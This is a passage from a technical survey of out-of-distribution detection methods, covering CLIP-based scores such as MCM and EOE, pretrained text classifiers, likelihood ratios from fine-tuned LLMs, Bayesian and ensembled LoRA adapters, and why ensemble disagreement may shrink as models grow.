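Some of the apparent benefit of pretraining may also come from seeing the test classes in advance. In a comparison of 54 models, the AUROC of MSP rose roughly in line with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, the pretraining data made more difference, and Transformers and ConvNeXt models pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD with almost no change in accuracy. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K, so these models had already trained on the supposedly new classes. That may be realistic for a developer who expects everyday objects, but it is weak evidence of how a model would handle something truly new.

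### Class names as outliers

CLIP allows a kind of detection that an ordinary classifier doesn't. It uses one network to turn images into vectors and another to turn text into vectors that can be compared directly with them. To build a classifier, a developer only has to write a phrase such as "a photo of a horse" for each class. The similarity s_i between an image and the phrase for class i is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

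The standard zero-shot detector, MCM (maximum concept matching, from 2022), applies the softmax to these similarities and takes the highest probability:

MCM = max_i exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K))

This score is MSP with cosine similarities in place of logits. The cosine similarities between image and text embeddings cover a narrow range, over which the exponential is nearly linear. The score therefore depends mainly on how far the best match exceeds the average match, much like ODIN's high-temperature score.

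MCM has trouble when an outlier resembles one of the classes. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a remedy called EOE. It asks a language model for the names of L classes that might be confused with the known ones, and adds those names to the softmax:

EOE = highest probability of a known class − 0.25 · highest probability of an outlier name

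Suppose the known classes are horse, cat and truck, and the language model generates the label "zebra". A photograph of a horse has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.18 to the known classes and 0.25 to "zebra". For a photograph of a zebra, the similarities in the same order are 0.27, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.32. MCM scores the horse at 0.358 and the zebra at 0.351, a gap of 0.007. EOE scores them at 0.204 and 0.189, which doubles the gap.

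The suggested names serve the same purpose as the auxiliary outliers in outlier exposure, but EOE needs no outlier images or training. It therefore can't reduce accuracy on noisy images, as outlier exposure can.

Cao and colleagues tested far-OOD detection with four specialised datasets (birds, cars, food and pets) as ID and photographs of nature, scenes and textures as outliers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, MCM missed 2.68% of outliers on average and EOE missed 0.21%. The maximum similarity without softmax, a simpler score that uses no outlier names, missed only 0.69%, so it achieved most of EOE's improvement over MCM.

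The harder tests are more informative. For near-OOD detection, the researchers used 10 ImageNet classes as ID and 20 similar ones as outliers, then swapped the two groups. For fine-grained detection, they split each specialised dataset in half, so the detector had to reject, for example, bird species that weren't on its list. They report that EOE reduced the share of outliers missed by 2.13 percentage points on the near-OOD tests and 3.59 on the fine-grained ones. If these gains are measured against MCM, as the far-OOD gain is, some of the improvement may again come from the choice of baseline.

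EOE also requires some knowledge of the outliers, because it uses a different prompt for each kind of test and a developer has to decide which kind of outlier to expect before choosing one. The far-OOD prompt is for things that look like the broad categories in the dataset, the near-OOD prompt is for lookalikes of each class, and the fine-grained prompt is for other members of the same category.

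### Text classifiers

Pretraining doesn't guarantee good detection on text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested BART, a pretrained language model, after training on Multi-NLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right 96.3% of the time on familiar examples.

With the threshold set to accept 95% of those examples, MSP missed 95.6% of outliers from SNLI, a similar dataset based on image captions. A detector that scored inputs at random would have missed 95%. On QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, MSP missed 82.6% and the maximum logit 88.4%. (The paper's main text gives a figure above 92% for QNLI, which doesn't match its own detailed results.)

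QNLI is a better example of failure than SNLI because its task is different from Multi-NLI's. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so the change from Multi-NLI to SNLI is covariate shift, and a user would probably want BART to answer.

Models that generate text can also score an input by the probability they assign to it. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector (2024)* compares two such scores from Llama models fine-tuned without any spam. The first is the likelihood of a message under the fine-tuned model. The second is the ratio of that likelihood to the message's likelihood under the original model, so that a message doesn't look suspicious merely because its wording is rare. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts a background distance for a similar reason.

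| Model | Spam emails, likelihood | Spam emails, ratio | Spam texts, likelihood | Spam texts, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 55.2% | 96.7% | 96.0% | 86.6% |
| Llama 13B | 53.4% | 93.3% | 95.7% | 81.0% |

The figures are AUROC. The ratio was far better on emails and clearly worse on text messages, so the best score depends on the dataset here too. The larger model did slightly worse in every column. Naive Bayes, a very simple classifier, beat both scores when trained on examples of spam, reaching 100.0% on emails and 98.8% on text messages.

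### Bayesian adapters

Nobody can afford to sample the posterior of a model with billions of weights, so researchers usually apply Bayesian methods only to a small add-on. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to them:

W = W₀ + BA

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W₀ has about 16.8 million weights, while A and B together have only 65,536 at rank 8. A Bayesian adapter keeps a distribution over A, B or both, and averages the predictions of several samples. An ensemble of adapters trains several pairs of A and B from different starting points. Neither method represents uncertainty about W₀, which contains almost everything the model has learned.

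*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these methods on Qwen3 models. The table shows the typical gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy on difficult multiple-choice science questions. BLoB is a variational method that learns a mean and a spread for each weight in A.

| Method | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Passes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
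| Plain adapter | 36.3 | 20.0 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | 8.4 | 6.4 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 34.8 | 20.0 | 10 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 24.5 | 14.7 | 10 |
| BLoB | 4.5 | 7.2 | 10 |

BLoB was the best of these on the smaller model, but temperature scaling was slightly better on the larger one and needed a tenth of the computation. In another test, the researchers varied the number of training examples from 160 to 10,234. The Bayesian methods gave better uncertainty estimates with few examples, but the results of all the methods converged as the training set grew. The Bayesian methods also helped in selecting which examples people should label next.

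In this benchmark's test closest to OOD detection, a model answers yes-or-no questions about noisy medical scans. Under heavy noise, the plain adapter still gave wrong answers with high confidence, while several Bayesian adapters became much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive. But with only two possible answers, temperature scaling can raise entropy without changing AUROC, so higher entropy on noisy scans is evidence of better detection only if entropy stays lower on clean ones.

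Other recent papers on Bayesian adapters have a similar emphasis. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, reduce the number of extra parameters a Bayesian adapter needs to about 1,000. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports accuracy gains of up to 4.0 points over standard LoRA on familiar tasks, and better calibration on some of them. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, randomly switch off parts of the adapter and also emphasise calibration.

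### Ensembles of adapters as detectors

*LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning (2023)* tests averaging fairly because it changes only the number of adapters, scoring both a single adapter and the ensemble with MSP. It fine-tunes LLaMA-13b on commonsense questions and uses exam questions from the MMLU collection as outliers.

*LoRA-Ensemble (2024)* applies the same score to image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 75.6% on CIFAR-10 images and 76.4% on SVHN. A single network with LoRA reached 80.0% and 85.9%, which also beat an ensemble of 16 ordinary networks. This may be because LoRA leaves the pretrained weights untouched. An ensemble of 16 LoRA adapters did best.

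Disagreement among adapters seems to be an unreliable signal on text. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles (2024)* reports results on question answering for entropy and for mutual information, which measures how much the adapters disagree. After training on commonsense questions, both scores tended to be higher on MMLU questions, but their AUROC was well short of 100%. After training on MMLU science questions, the AUROC for mutual information fell below 50% in one comparison. The adapters tended to disagree more about new science questions than about questions from a subject they hadn't trained on, probably because science questions are harder.

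No published experiment appears to settle the matter for language models. It would have to compare a plain adapter, a Bayesian adapter and an ensemble as detectors, using the same base model, outliers and score, and report the computing resources each one needs. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs (2026)* covers part of this comparison. Its detectors include ensembles of five adapters, models that measure how improbable a text is, and language models prompted to spot unusual inputs.

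### Does disagreement shrink as models grow?

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that disagreement will remain useful in very large models. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts with what happens when each member of an ensemble is itself an ensemble. Take four networks, two of which predict (0.9, 0.1) and two (0.1, 0.9). Their mutual information is 0.37. Now pair each network with one that disagrees with it and average within the pairs. Both pairs predict (0.5, 0.5), so the mutual information between them is zero. The disagreement still exists, but it is hidden inside the pairs:

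total disagreement = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

As the groups grow, their averages converge and the first term goes to zero. Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and divided them into groups of 1 to 12. As the groups got bigger, mutual information on SVHN house numbers shrank and AUROC slowly fell too.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like such a group, because each layer averages over many units. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on MNIST, mutual information fell as the networks became wider, on both digits and pictures of clothing. But AUROC rose slightly, which is possible because shrinking all the scores does not hurt detection if outliers still rank higher. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found a similar loss of disagreement on CIFAR-10, where detection got significantly worse.

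Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement by extracting ten subnetworks from one wide MNIST network. Together they had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the same width. But the original wide network still detected outliers better than the ten subnetworks when entropy was the score.
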